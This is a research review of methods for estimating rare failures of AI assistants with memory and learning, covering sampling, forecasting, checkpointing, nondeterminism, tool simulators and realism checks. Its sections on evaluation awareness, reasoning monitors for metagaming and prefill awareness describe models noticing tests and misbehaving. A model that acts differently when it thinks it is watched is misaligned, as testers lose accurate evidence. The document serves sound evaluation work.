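The most thoroughly checked experiment is also the furthest from real use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a transformer's most likely next token. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were strings of random tokens of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model 65,536 times.

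Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, which shifted the random inputs towards tokens that raised the target's score and then weighted the results to correct for the shift. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations or its output scores without searching for an input that triggers the target. All four methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton obtained the true values from 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would still occur only about four times.

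Their input tokens were independent of one another and the output was a single token. In a conversation, each message depends on the earlier ones, and the failures of interest may take many replies to develop.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling, too, often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns zero. They applied splitting to the activations of small transformers, raising the required score step by step. Their method had less bias than Wu and Hilton's best activation method, but the older method did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears missing a serious failure might reasonably prefer Wu and Hilton's method.

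Splitting also works with commercial models through ordinary access. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts, keep the ones with the most severe responses, and change those slightly to find prompts with even more severe responses. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

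Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead of searching. They measure each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest p grows with the number of queries. They found that −log p for the worst query often shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more falls of a third bring it to 2.05, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 13%.

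Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in a test set and extrapolated by up to a factor of 1,000. In their misuse tests, forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The misses that were large as ratios involved very small probabilities.

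Another of their experiments comes closer to testing states. They generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that stay in a model's context) for ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions under each one. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. A tester could similarly probe the end states of 1,000 histories repeatedly and extrapolate to the worst state among 100,000 users. This would show how bad the worst-affected user's assistant is likely to be, which can't be seen from an average failure rate.

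Such a forecast assumes that the worst states in deployment are more extreme versions of those in the test. The trend can't predict new behavior that starts when a store reaches its size limit if no test history is long enough to reach that limit. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so they did not measure what happens when use changes.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often randomly sampling a model's replies to a fixed prompt produces a bad one. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a steering vector to its activations, sample replies from it, and weight each reply by its probability under the normal model. The unsafe version must be able to produce every reply the normal one could. To ensure this, and to keep the weights manageable,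 they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the normal model after the first few tokens.

Angell and colleagues' results show why a few replies per prompt are not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Importance sampling matched such brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions.

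Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with 10,000 replies. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. One rewording, which was not designed as an attack, raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. The text that builds up in a long history could plausibly have a similar effect, so an estimate for one state may be a poor guide to the next.

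Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations of several turns, with a simulated user and one ratio per reply, but leave testing it to future work. Over a long history, those ratios would multiply and cause the same problem that makes whole-history weights unusable. Their method of switching back to the normal model suggests a way to avoid this. A tester could steer a single early reply, such as the one in which the assistant writes a note, and let the normal model write the others. The weight would then depend on only the steered reply. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and nobody appears to have tried it on accumulated state.

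### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

Automated driving is the closest field in which engineers have applied these methods to long interactions. A simulated car may drive for hours before anything dangerous happens, and other drivers react to it throughout. *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* (2024) cites earlier work on importance sampling for lane changes. In *Nature*, Feng and colleagues (2023) used dense reinforcement learning, a form of learning from rewards, to validate the safety of autonomous vehicles. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses it to generate test environments.

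According to *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), such methods can actively expose failure cases. Finding a crash does not show how often it would happen on the road, so testers still have to weight the results to estimate its frequency.

A long drive can avoid extreme weights if the tester changes the traffic only at dangerous moments. Suppose another car cuts in at one in 10,000 such moments, and the simulator raises this to one in 10. A crash after a single cut-in then counts as roughly a thousandth of a crash. With three such moments in each drive, 10,000 drives have an effective sample size of about 7,300. If the simulator made the same change at 1,000 moments in every drive, the average squared weight would exceed 10⁴⁵ and the results would be useless.

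The same approach would suit an assistant whose failures have recent causes, such as a tool error just before an agent deletes the wrong file. The tester could make tool errors more common at that point and leave the rest of the history unchanged. Failures caused by accumulated state are harder to oversample because the cause may come months earlier. A cut-in is visibly dangerous within seconds, but a tester looking at the third of forty sessions may have no way to tell that a note the assistant has just stored will matter in the last one.

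## Saving and restoring the model and its surroundings

A tester has to restore the system from a checkpoint to branch a hundred runs from one risky state, or to probe a history at turn 300 and then continue to turn 1,000. A text file may be enough for a chatbot whose only state is its context. An agent that takes notes, edits files and retrains some of its weights needs a much larger checkpoint. If one small part is missing from the checkpoint, the restored agent may still seem to work for a while.

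### What a checkpoint has to hold

Pacchiardi and colleagues note that tools, permissions and connections to other software also affect what a system does in particular situations. A full checkpoint would therefore cover all of the following:

| Part | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | All text the model has received or written, including standing instructions, tool results and summaries | The model continues a different conversation |
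| Memory store | The notes, with their dates and any usage counts | The system loses facts or treats old ones as new |
| Retrieval index | The index and the version of the model that built it | The same question brings up different notes |
| Fast weights | The changed parameters, the optimiser's running terms and any text waiting for the next update | The next update goes in a different direction |
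| Versions | The slow weights, system prompt, tool descriptions and sampling settings | A change of version looks like an effect of history |
| Randomness | The seed and the generator's current position | The tester can't repeat a surprising reply |
| Clock | The date the system sees and its scheduled jobs | Notes expire at the wrong time |
| Surroundings | Files, accounts, other users' entries in a shared store, and the simulated user's own memory | The world no longer matches what the system remembers |

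A transformer keeps a cache of intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads in each. With 128 numbers per head for each key and each value, and two bytes per number, the cache grows by about 131 kilobytes per token. A context of 100,000 tokens then needs about 13 gigabytes, while its text takes less than one megabyte. A tester with many checkpoints will usually save the text and let the model rebuild the cache, which gives almost, but not exactly, the same numbers.

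It is easy to forget to save the optimiser's terms. The Titans memory described earlier has a matrix M and a running total S of recent corrections. Suppose M does not fade, β and η are both 0.5, and the memory starts at 0 and stores the value 1 under the same key twice. It then returns 1, and S is 0.5. If a checkpoint saves M but resets S to 0, the restored copy also returns 1, so a quick check would not reveal the error. When the same pair arrives a third time, the original moves to 1.25 and the restored copy stays at 1.

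Tandon and colleagues' model has a similar hidden part, since it takes a training step about every thousand tokens. A checkpoint made 700 tokens after the last step has to include those 700 tokens and record that the model hasn't trained on them yet. In a model such as Hope, whose blocks update at different intervals, the checkpoint needs a counter for each block.

Relying on the real clock can make a system lose notes too early or keep them too long. If a store deletes notes after 90 days, a state saved in June and restored in October may lose all its notes at once. If a simulated year runs in an afternoon, every note carries the same date and none expires. The tester can avoid both errors by giving the system a simulated clock and saving its time with the rest of the state.

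### One copy for each probe

With a complete checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Run the history to the chosen length with updates on, as in deployment.
2. Let any background work finish, such as a job that summarises old notes. Then pause updates and stop the simulated clock.
3. Save every part of the state.
4. Restore one copy and compare it with the original on a few fixed inputs, followed by a few ordinary turns with updates on. Do this on a second copy of the original as well, so that the check leaves no trace.
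5. Start a new copy from the checkpoint for each probe, and record the output. To measure a failure rate, use several copies per probe with different random seeds.
6. Delete the copies, along with any files and messages they produced, and continue the history from the checkpoint.

Step 2 prevents saving the system halfway through a change. If a job has deleted ten old notes but has not yet written the summary that replaces them, a checkpoint taken at that moment would contain neither the notes nor the summary.

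Unless each probe runs on a separate copy of the saved state, it becomes part of the history for the next one. Suppose an assistant would help forge an invoice in 20% of attempts from a given state, but only in 10% once an earlier forgery request is in its context. A tester who runs 40 probes in one conversation should expect 0.2 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.1 failures, a rate of about 10%. Running them on 40 separate copies would give 8 failures on average, which is the correct rate of 20%. Adding more probes to the same conversation would move the measured rate further from 20% and closer to 10%.

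The copies must not share anything they can write to. If they all use one database, a note that one copy writes during its probe may turn up in another copy's search results. A shared folder or test email account can cause the same problem.

Read-only probes, like those of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, are an alternative to copies if the tester can block all writes to the store. An outside evaluator who has only ordinary user accounts can neither make copies nor block writes. The remaining option is to build the same history in many accounts and use each for one probe, which multiplies the work of building the history by the number of probes. The accounts will also differ a little, since the assistant won't reply identically in all of them.

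Branching also partly answers Barez's objection that a learning model would learn from its tests, because deleting a copy also deletes whatever it learned. Tests on a live system still change it, unless the provider can branch the deployed state too.

### When pausing hides the behaviour

Testing a paused copy measures f(z, x), the failure probability in the earlier formula, for one fixed state. This test cannot reveal failures that arise only because the system keeps updating during the exchange.

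The delta-rule memory from the opening example ended at (0.315, −0.58) and returned 0.315 for the key (1, 0). Suppose a probe first supplies a value of 1 for this key and then queries it. The memory still returns 0.315 if updates are paused, but returns 0.6575 if they are on, because it moves halfway towards the new value. Pausing can change even the first reply in layers like those of Sun and colleagues, which update on an input before they compute the output.

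The difference can be much larger over several sessions. Suppose a user makes the same unsafe request in ten sessions and complains after each refusal. The chance of compliance starts at 2%, and each stored complaint adds 3 percentage points. Ten paused copies would each comply 2% of the time, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be about 18%. For a single copy that keeps updating, the chance of at least one would be about 82%.

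The tester doesn't need to pause updates inside the copy, since it will be deleted anyway. A tester can run each probe in both a paused copy and an updating one. For a single question to a system that updates only after it has replied, the two copies should give matching results. A large difference would show that the system learned from the probe, and the tester should then continue the probe in the updating copy over more turns or sessions. Both cases still require the pause in step 2 because it protects the save.

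### The same input, different outputs

Two copies of the same checkpoint can give different replies to the same probe. The most familiar reason is sampling, the random choice of each token. But identical copies often produce different text on ordinary servers even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most likely token.

The cause starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which yields 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the answer is 0.1. In another demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

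Thinking Machines Lab showed that such differences arise mainly from how servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so a user's reply can change with the number of other people using the server. Many people had blamed the thousands of parallel processors inside a graphics chip, which might finish in a different order each time. But for a given batch size, the operations in a model's normal forward computation add numbers in a fixed order, and repeating a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result.

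To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 with "New York City".

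Gond and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches of changing size. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token, most had almost no further matching stretches. A rounding error rarely changes which token the model picks, but when it does, the model continues from a different text.

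Moving a checkpoint to another machine can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number of GPUs, the GPU version or the batch size can alter responses considerably. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and final answer.

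Restoring a conversation from text is another source of variation. During the original conversation, the model computed its cache for its own replies one token at a time. When it rebuilds the cache, it reads the whole text in large blocks, which changes the order of addition. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that two small models gave to every possible next token under such changes. They counted two results as equal only if every bit matched:

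| Software and mode | Model | Different batches | Read in blocks or token by token | Saved or recomputed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | Llama3.1-8B | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM, normal | Gemma3-4B | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
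| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | Gemma3-4B | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |

vLLM and SGLang are widely used programs for running language models, and Triton and FA3 are two versions of the code for attention. Most of these mismatches would leave the chosen token unchanged. Still, a setting that makes one model repeat exactly can fail on another, and a setting that handles changing batches may not handle a restored conversation. A tester who needs exact repetition has to check it with the same model and software, by restoring a checkpoint and comparing.

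### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab proposes fixing this with code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which it calls *batch-invariant*. With this code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds in normal mode, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

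Other groups soon made deterministic inference faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from its deterministic mode. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced just one.

Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second when it ran large jobs in that mode. The loss can be greater on a shared server. With 11 requests in progress, speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of them needed an exact result, because the whole batch had to use the slower code. This matters more to a company that tests on the servers its customers use than to one with a separate test server on which every request needs the same treatment.

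Their own system generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. It also replaces the cached keys and values, because a cache with slightly different numbers could change a later token even when all the tokens so far agree. When every request needed an exact result, the system had to recompute 11% of tokens in the worst workload and less than 3% in the others.

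Several later designs keep the standard code and control the shape of the batches instead. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and reports 15 to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the runs being compared, which wastes computation when few requests are running. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant code for both training and use, and its developer calls the overhead during text generation negligible. These figures come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the overhead of exact repetition has clearly fallen since September 2025.

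Qin and colleagues proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that their software gives the same result however it batches, splits or caches a request. The software passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang but generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

The proof covers a single graphics chip and a fixed model, compiler and configuration. It doesn't cover models that summarise past text in a recurrent state, including Gated DeltaNet, which builds on the delta rule. Qin and colleagues explain that such a model reads a block of text with one formula and generates one token with another, and that these mathematically equal formulas can round differently. The strongest guarantee available therefore excludes the models most similar to those with fast weights.

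Models that train during use also need a backward computation, which works out how to change the weights. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common form of this computation for attention adds numbers in whichever order the processors finish, which can make results differ between runs. LMSYS had to replace that part of the software and fix several other settings to make two complete training runs identical. The two runs of an 8-billion-parameter model then produced the same curves, so exact repetition is possible even when the weights change. But this was ordinary training in a controlled setting, and apparently no one has published the same check for a deployed model that learns from its users.

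### Repeating a run and repeating a rate

Exact repetition is most useful for finding causes. If a restored agent always deletes the same file, the tester can remove one note from its memory and run it again. If the agent no longer deletes the file, the deletion depended on the note. Without exact repetition, the tester would need many runs with the note and many without it to rule out chance.

To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs new runs from the same state to fail equally often. Suppose an assistant leaves out an important warning in 10% of its replies from a certain state. If 100 copies use the same seed on deterministic software, the tester sees either 100 warnings or none. With 400 different seeds, the measured rate will usually be within 3 percentage points of 10%, and a second laboratory using another 400 seeds should get a similar figure even if none of the replies match.

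Gond and colleagues list evaluation runs and safety audits among the tasks that require bit-for-bit repetition, but estimating a failure rate doesn't require it. An exactly repeatable run could mislead someone who treats it as typical. In the Feynman experiment, the most common answer appeared in only 7.8% of normal runs, so no single answer could represent them all. A tester can record a list of 400 seeds and run the test with each one, using software such as SGLang's deterministic mode, which accepts a seed for each request. The tester can then estimate the failure rate from all the runs and reproduce any one failure from its seed.

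Small differences matter more when a system's outputs become part of its stored state. When a frozen model answers separate questions, a changed word affects only the rest of that reply, but an assistant with a memory may write the word into a note and reread it for months. Suppose rounding changes a stored note in 2% of sessions. After 100 sessions, about 87% of reruns will contain at least one different note, even though each session alone looks almost perfectly repeatable. Many of these differences will be harmless, and a memory that fades will lose some of them, but others may affect which notes the system writes next.

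The nearest measured case comes from reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems, using one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. The two programs rounded slightly differently, and the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless their results matched bit for bit or importance weights corrected for the mismatch. This shows that differences too small to notice in a single reply can add up when a model trains on what it writes. But it was one experiment, and the mismatch lasted throughout training, so it doesn't show that an occasional rounding error would cause a similar collapse in an assistant.

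### States that outlive their model version

Even a perfect copy of a state may be wrong for the next version of the model. In the earlier example, the delta-rule memory was (0.315, −0.58) and the key (1, 0) represented the question. If a new version represents the same question by the key (0.6, 0.8), the answer changes from 0.315 to −0.275 even though the memory is unchanged, because the new version reads the memory with a different key from the one used to store the value.

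The best-studied example comes from reinforcement learning. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) describes R2D2, a program trained to play 57 Atari games. R2D2 has a recurrent network, stores past games and learns from short sequences drawn from them. When a sequence starts in the middle of a game, the network needs the state it would have had at that point. Replaying every game from the beginning to recover that state would take too much computation.

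*Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) summarises the choices that the R2D2 team compared. The simplest is to start each sequence from a state of all zeros, which prevents the network from learning to use anything that happened earlier. Another is to save the state during the original game and load it later. But the network's weights have changed since then, so the saved state is *stale*, meaning that the current network would have produced a different one. A third choice is *burn-in*, in which the network first processes an earlier part of the game without learning from it, so that its state has time to become realistic.

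According to that summary, saved states reduced the errors in the network's predictions of future reward much more than burn-in did, and the R2D2 team recommended using both. The network loads the old state, runs through the burn-in steps with its current weights, and only then starts to learn. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) also recommends saving a stretch of earlier history and the state at its start. Its experiments used a longer burn-in and shorter learning sequences than R2D2 to reduce the remaining error.

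*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) reports that R2D2 used 40 burn-in steps before each sequence of 80. A third of the images the network processed therefore served only to prepare its state. Whether 40 steps are enough depends on how fast the network forgets. In a fading memory, about 1.5% of the error in the old state would remain if γ = 0.9, and about 67% if γ = 0.99.

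Staleness doesn't always do much harm. When Clark and colleagues deliberately gave their recurrent network image data from an older version of itself, its scores fell only slightly. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) concludes that the problem needs more study and suggests that it may be smaller when a program learns only from its own recent games.

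For an assistant, the remedy depends on where the state is stored. A new version can read old notes, although it may interpret them differently. A retrieval index usually stores each note as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the new version comes with a new method for producing those numbers, someone has to rebuild the index from the notes. A conversation's cached keys and values work only with the version that produced them, but the new version can recompute them from the text.

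Fast weights are the hardest case because the tester has no readable record of what produced them unless the history was kept. After a small patch to the slow weights, the tester could try R2D2's method of loading the old fast weights and running the user's most recent sessions through the patched model. The tester could check whether this burn-in is long enough by comparing the results with full reruns of a few users' histories. If the model has been retrained from scratch, only a full rerun is safe. Developers who plan to test models with fast weights should therefore save histories as well as checkpoints.

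R2D2 supports this only by analogy. Its weights changed gradually while it learned, whereas two releases of a commercial model can differ in size and design. Its developers also wanted higher game scores, and a small error in the state matters less for raising scores than for measuring a rare failure. Apparently no one has tested burn-in on an assistant that changes its own weights.

### Files, tools and services

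An agent's files are fairly easy to restore. The tester can run the agent in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own copy of the files and programs, and copy the container for each branch. Services outside the container are harder to restore. The tester can't unsend an email or roll back a customer database that other people are using, and a website may have changed since the original run.

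Williams and colleagues describe a dilemma for coding agents. A typical task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on the state of files and services at the time, and that state may be impossible to rebuild fully. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test should predict, such as leaked data or destructive changes.

Their solution is a *tool simulator*, a second language model that writes the result a tool would probably have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The original agent was GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each task with simulated tools. GPT-5.4 also served as the simulator, with four aids:

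- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. For a similar call it can adapt the old result. It can also reproduce faults such as a service that was briefly offline, which is important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The code as it was.** The simulator has a container with the project's files from the time of the original task, including files that had not yet entered the project's official history. It can run commands there and return the actual output, provided they need nothing from outside.
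- **Past tool results.** A searchable database of calls and responses from other conversations shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to services.** The simulator can look up what a network request would probably have returned, but it can't change anything.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a task and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

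This is a strong result for single tasks, particularly because the two endings came from different agents, whose styles could have given the judge a clue. But it depends on the judge, and Williams and colleagues tuned the simulator against that judge over eight rounds, although they also used those rounds to strengthen the judge. A person or another company's model might notice signs that GPT-5.4 overlooks in text written by GPT-5.4. The sample was also random only among tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, so it probably left out work spread over many outside services.

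A simulated run can look real and still lead to the wrong failure rate, so the team also had GPT-5.4 redo the ends of its own tasks with simulated tools. It misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs. This comparison is more relevant to a release decision than whether the runs look real, but it only covers an agent whose choices resemble those in the original run. The first of the simulation aids becomes less useful as a new agent takes a different path, so the most novel behaviour is the hardest to simulate well.

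Long histories would add requirements that these tests did not cover. If an agent sends an invoice through a simulated email service on Monday, the message must still be in the sent folder on Thursday, and the customer's reply must refer to the right amount. The simulator therefore needs a record of everything it has made up, and the checkpoint should include that record along with the agent's memory. Read-only access also returns today's data, which could contradict a history set six months ago. An agent with a memory might store the conflicting data as fact, or delete its earlier notes as wrong.

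## Checking that test states match deployed ones

A tester can carefully sample, replay and restore histories and still produce states that few real users' assistants ever reach. Four checks can reveal this mismatch, from weakest to strongest: comparing summary statistics of test and deployed states, training a classifier to tell the two apart, giving both the same probes, and comparing the forecast failure rate with the rate after release.

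The first three checks compare test states with deployed ones, so they can't be run on a candidate model, which has no deployed states yet. The tester can instead check the method for building test states by applying it to the model already in service and comparing the results with that model's deployed states.

### Summary statistics

Some properties are easy to measure in any state, such as its age in days and turns, the number and topics of its stored notes, and how far its fast weights have moved from their released values. The tester should compare whole distributions of these properties, because averages can match even when the distributions differ. For example, if every test store holds 200 notes, while half the deployed stores hold 10 and half hold 390, both averages are 200. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares real and simulated dialogues in this way on eight dimensions,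 including length, emotion and errors.

A distance between test and deployed states also needs a baseline, such as the distance between two groups of real users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Two groups of real users with similar goals scored 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The lowest scores among 24 simulators were 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and the simulator with the lowest writing score had trained on overlapping data.

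When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because conversations about the same task share much of their vocabulary. The choice of summary can therefore hide a large mismatch. Measuring only how far the weights have moved can also hide one. Delta-rule memories of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are equally far from a fresh state of (0, 0), but for the key (1, 0) the first returns 0.5 and the second returns 0.

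### Training a classifier

A classifier can use combinations of features to detect differences that summaries of each feature miss. The tester trains it to distinguish test states from deployed ones, then measures its accuracy on new states. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy means that the classifier found no usable difference.

In *ConvApparel* (2026), simulated shoppers fitted to human data matched people more closely on summary statistics than a simulator given only instructions did. But a trained classifier that was about 99% accurate on new human conversations gave all the simulators near-zero realism scores. *MIMESIS* (2026) likewise found that the simulators with the most human-like style were not the hardest to distinguish from people.

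A classifier can also reach high accuracy by relying on an irrelevant difference between test and deployed histories. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a classifier could perfectly distinguish simulated conversations from real ones when its input included the assistant's turns, because different assistants had written the two sets. The researchers therefore used only the users' turns. A tester should find out which features the classifier relies on before concluding that the histories are wrong.

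Low accuracy in telling simulated transcripts from real ones is weak evidence that they match if the test is small. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged 64 transcripts with an overall accuracy of 51.6%, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 64%. Only 16 of the transcripts were real, so calling all of them simulated would have scored 75%. The annotators accepted 75% of the real transcripts as human, and the overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 56% of the simulated ones.

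Even the best possible classifier for telling test states from deployed ones could miss rare states that matter. Let D be the largest difference between test and deployed states in the share that have any given property. The classifier's best possible accuracy is then 1/2 + D/2, and the two groups' failure rates on the same probes can differ by as much as D. Suppose 1 in 1,000 deployed states has a feature that no test state has, and the groups otherwise match. The best possible accuracy is 50.05%, and the tester would need nearly 4 million states to distinguish that from 50%. If the missing states fail on 30% of probes, they add 30 failures per 100,000 probes, which is more than GPT-5.4's observed rate in half of OpenAI's 20 categories.

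### OpenAI's evaluation-awareness test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues used it to check replay. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. Two monitors also searched the tested model's reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and the other for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about oversight.

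| | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector called it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Most of the real conversations that the detector wrongly flagged as tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. All three rates were slightly lower in replays than in real traffic. This supports the realism of replay, because an obviously artificial setting would have raised the rates.

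OpenAI's test doesn't fully support its conclusion that models don't seem able to distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, because the detector never had to tell them apart. It classified each transcript by whether it looked like an evaluation, mostly based on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a particular file. Replay preserves that format because it keeps the real users' messages. Two sets of transcripts can each contain 5% that look like tests and still differ in ways that don't make a conversation look like a test, such as a missing memory note.

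The test also used GPT-5.2 to continue conversations from its own deployment, whereas in a forecast for a new model, the earlier assistant turns come from its predecessor.

### Whether models notice another model's words

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise earlier assistant turns that they did not write. They measured whether a model correctly identifies such text when asked (*detection*) and whether it returns to its usual behaviour instead of following the text (*resistance*).

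One experiment tested whether models notice inserted text that contradicts their harmless preferences. If a model consistently preferred independent video games to blockbusters, for example, the researchers might insert an earlier reply in which it chose blockbusters, then ask for its final answer. Across three ways of inserting text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of these insertions, and it never disowned its own text. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases. Testers who only ask a model whether it noticed a foreign turn will therefore miss many cases in which its behaviour departs from that turn.

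A second experiment replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and tested whether 14 models could spot the replacements. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, the models almost never commented on the replacements.

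Superficial cues explain part of the detection. Some models were more likely to claim successful coding work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.5 cited as evidence hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in some replies, and removing these tags substantially changed the results. A tester should therefore remove such traces before replaying a log.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model recognises its immediate predecessor, whose style may be much closer to its own. Their results show that recognition is possible, but not how often it distorts a forecast like OpenAI's.

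### Giving both kinds of state the same probes

A more direct check is to copy real states, with the users' permission, and give the copies the same probes as the test states. As with reordered histories, the tester should compare the results probe by probe. With 1,000 states of each kind, one reply from each and a failure rate near 3%, the margin of error on the difference in failure rates is about 1.5 percentage points. This check can therefore find large mismatches in common failures but can't confirm a match for rare ones.

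Results can also match for one group of users but not another. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a purchase. Customers simulated from real buyers came about as close to buying as those buyers did, but customers simulated from non-buyers came closer than the real non-buyers had. A check limited to buyers would have missed this difference, so histories that end with a dissatisfied user leaving need a separate comparison.

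If the test uses simulated users, the tester can also check how they behave with a different assistant. *ConvApparel* fits simulated shoppers only to conversations with a good recommendation system, then has them use a bad one. This check is useful for a candidate model because its users will encounter behaviour that the old logs don't contain.

Shared probes can still miss any failure that none of them provokes, including failures that develop only over several sessions.

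### Observed rates and the age of the sample

Comparing the forecast with the observed failure rate is the strongest check because it measures the quantity of interest. But it comes too late to inform the release, and a match can be accidental if environment and prefix errors cancel.

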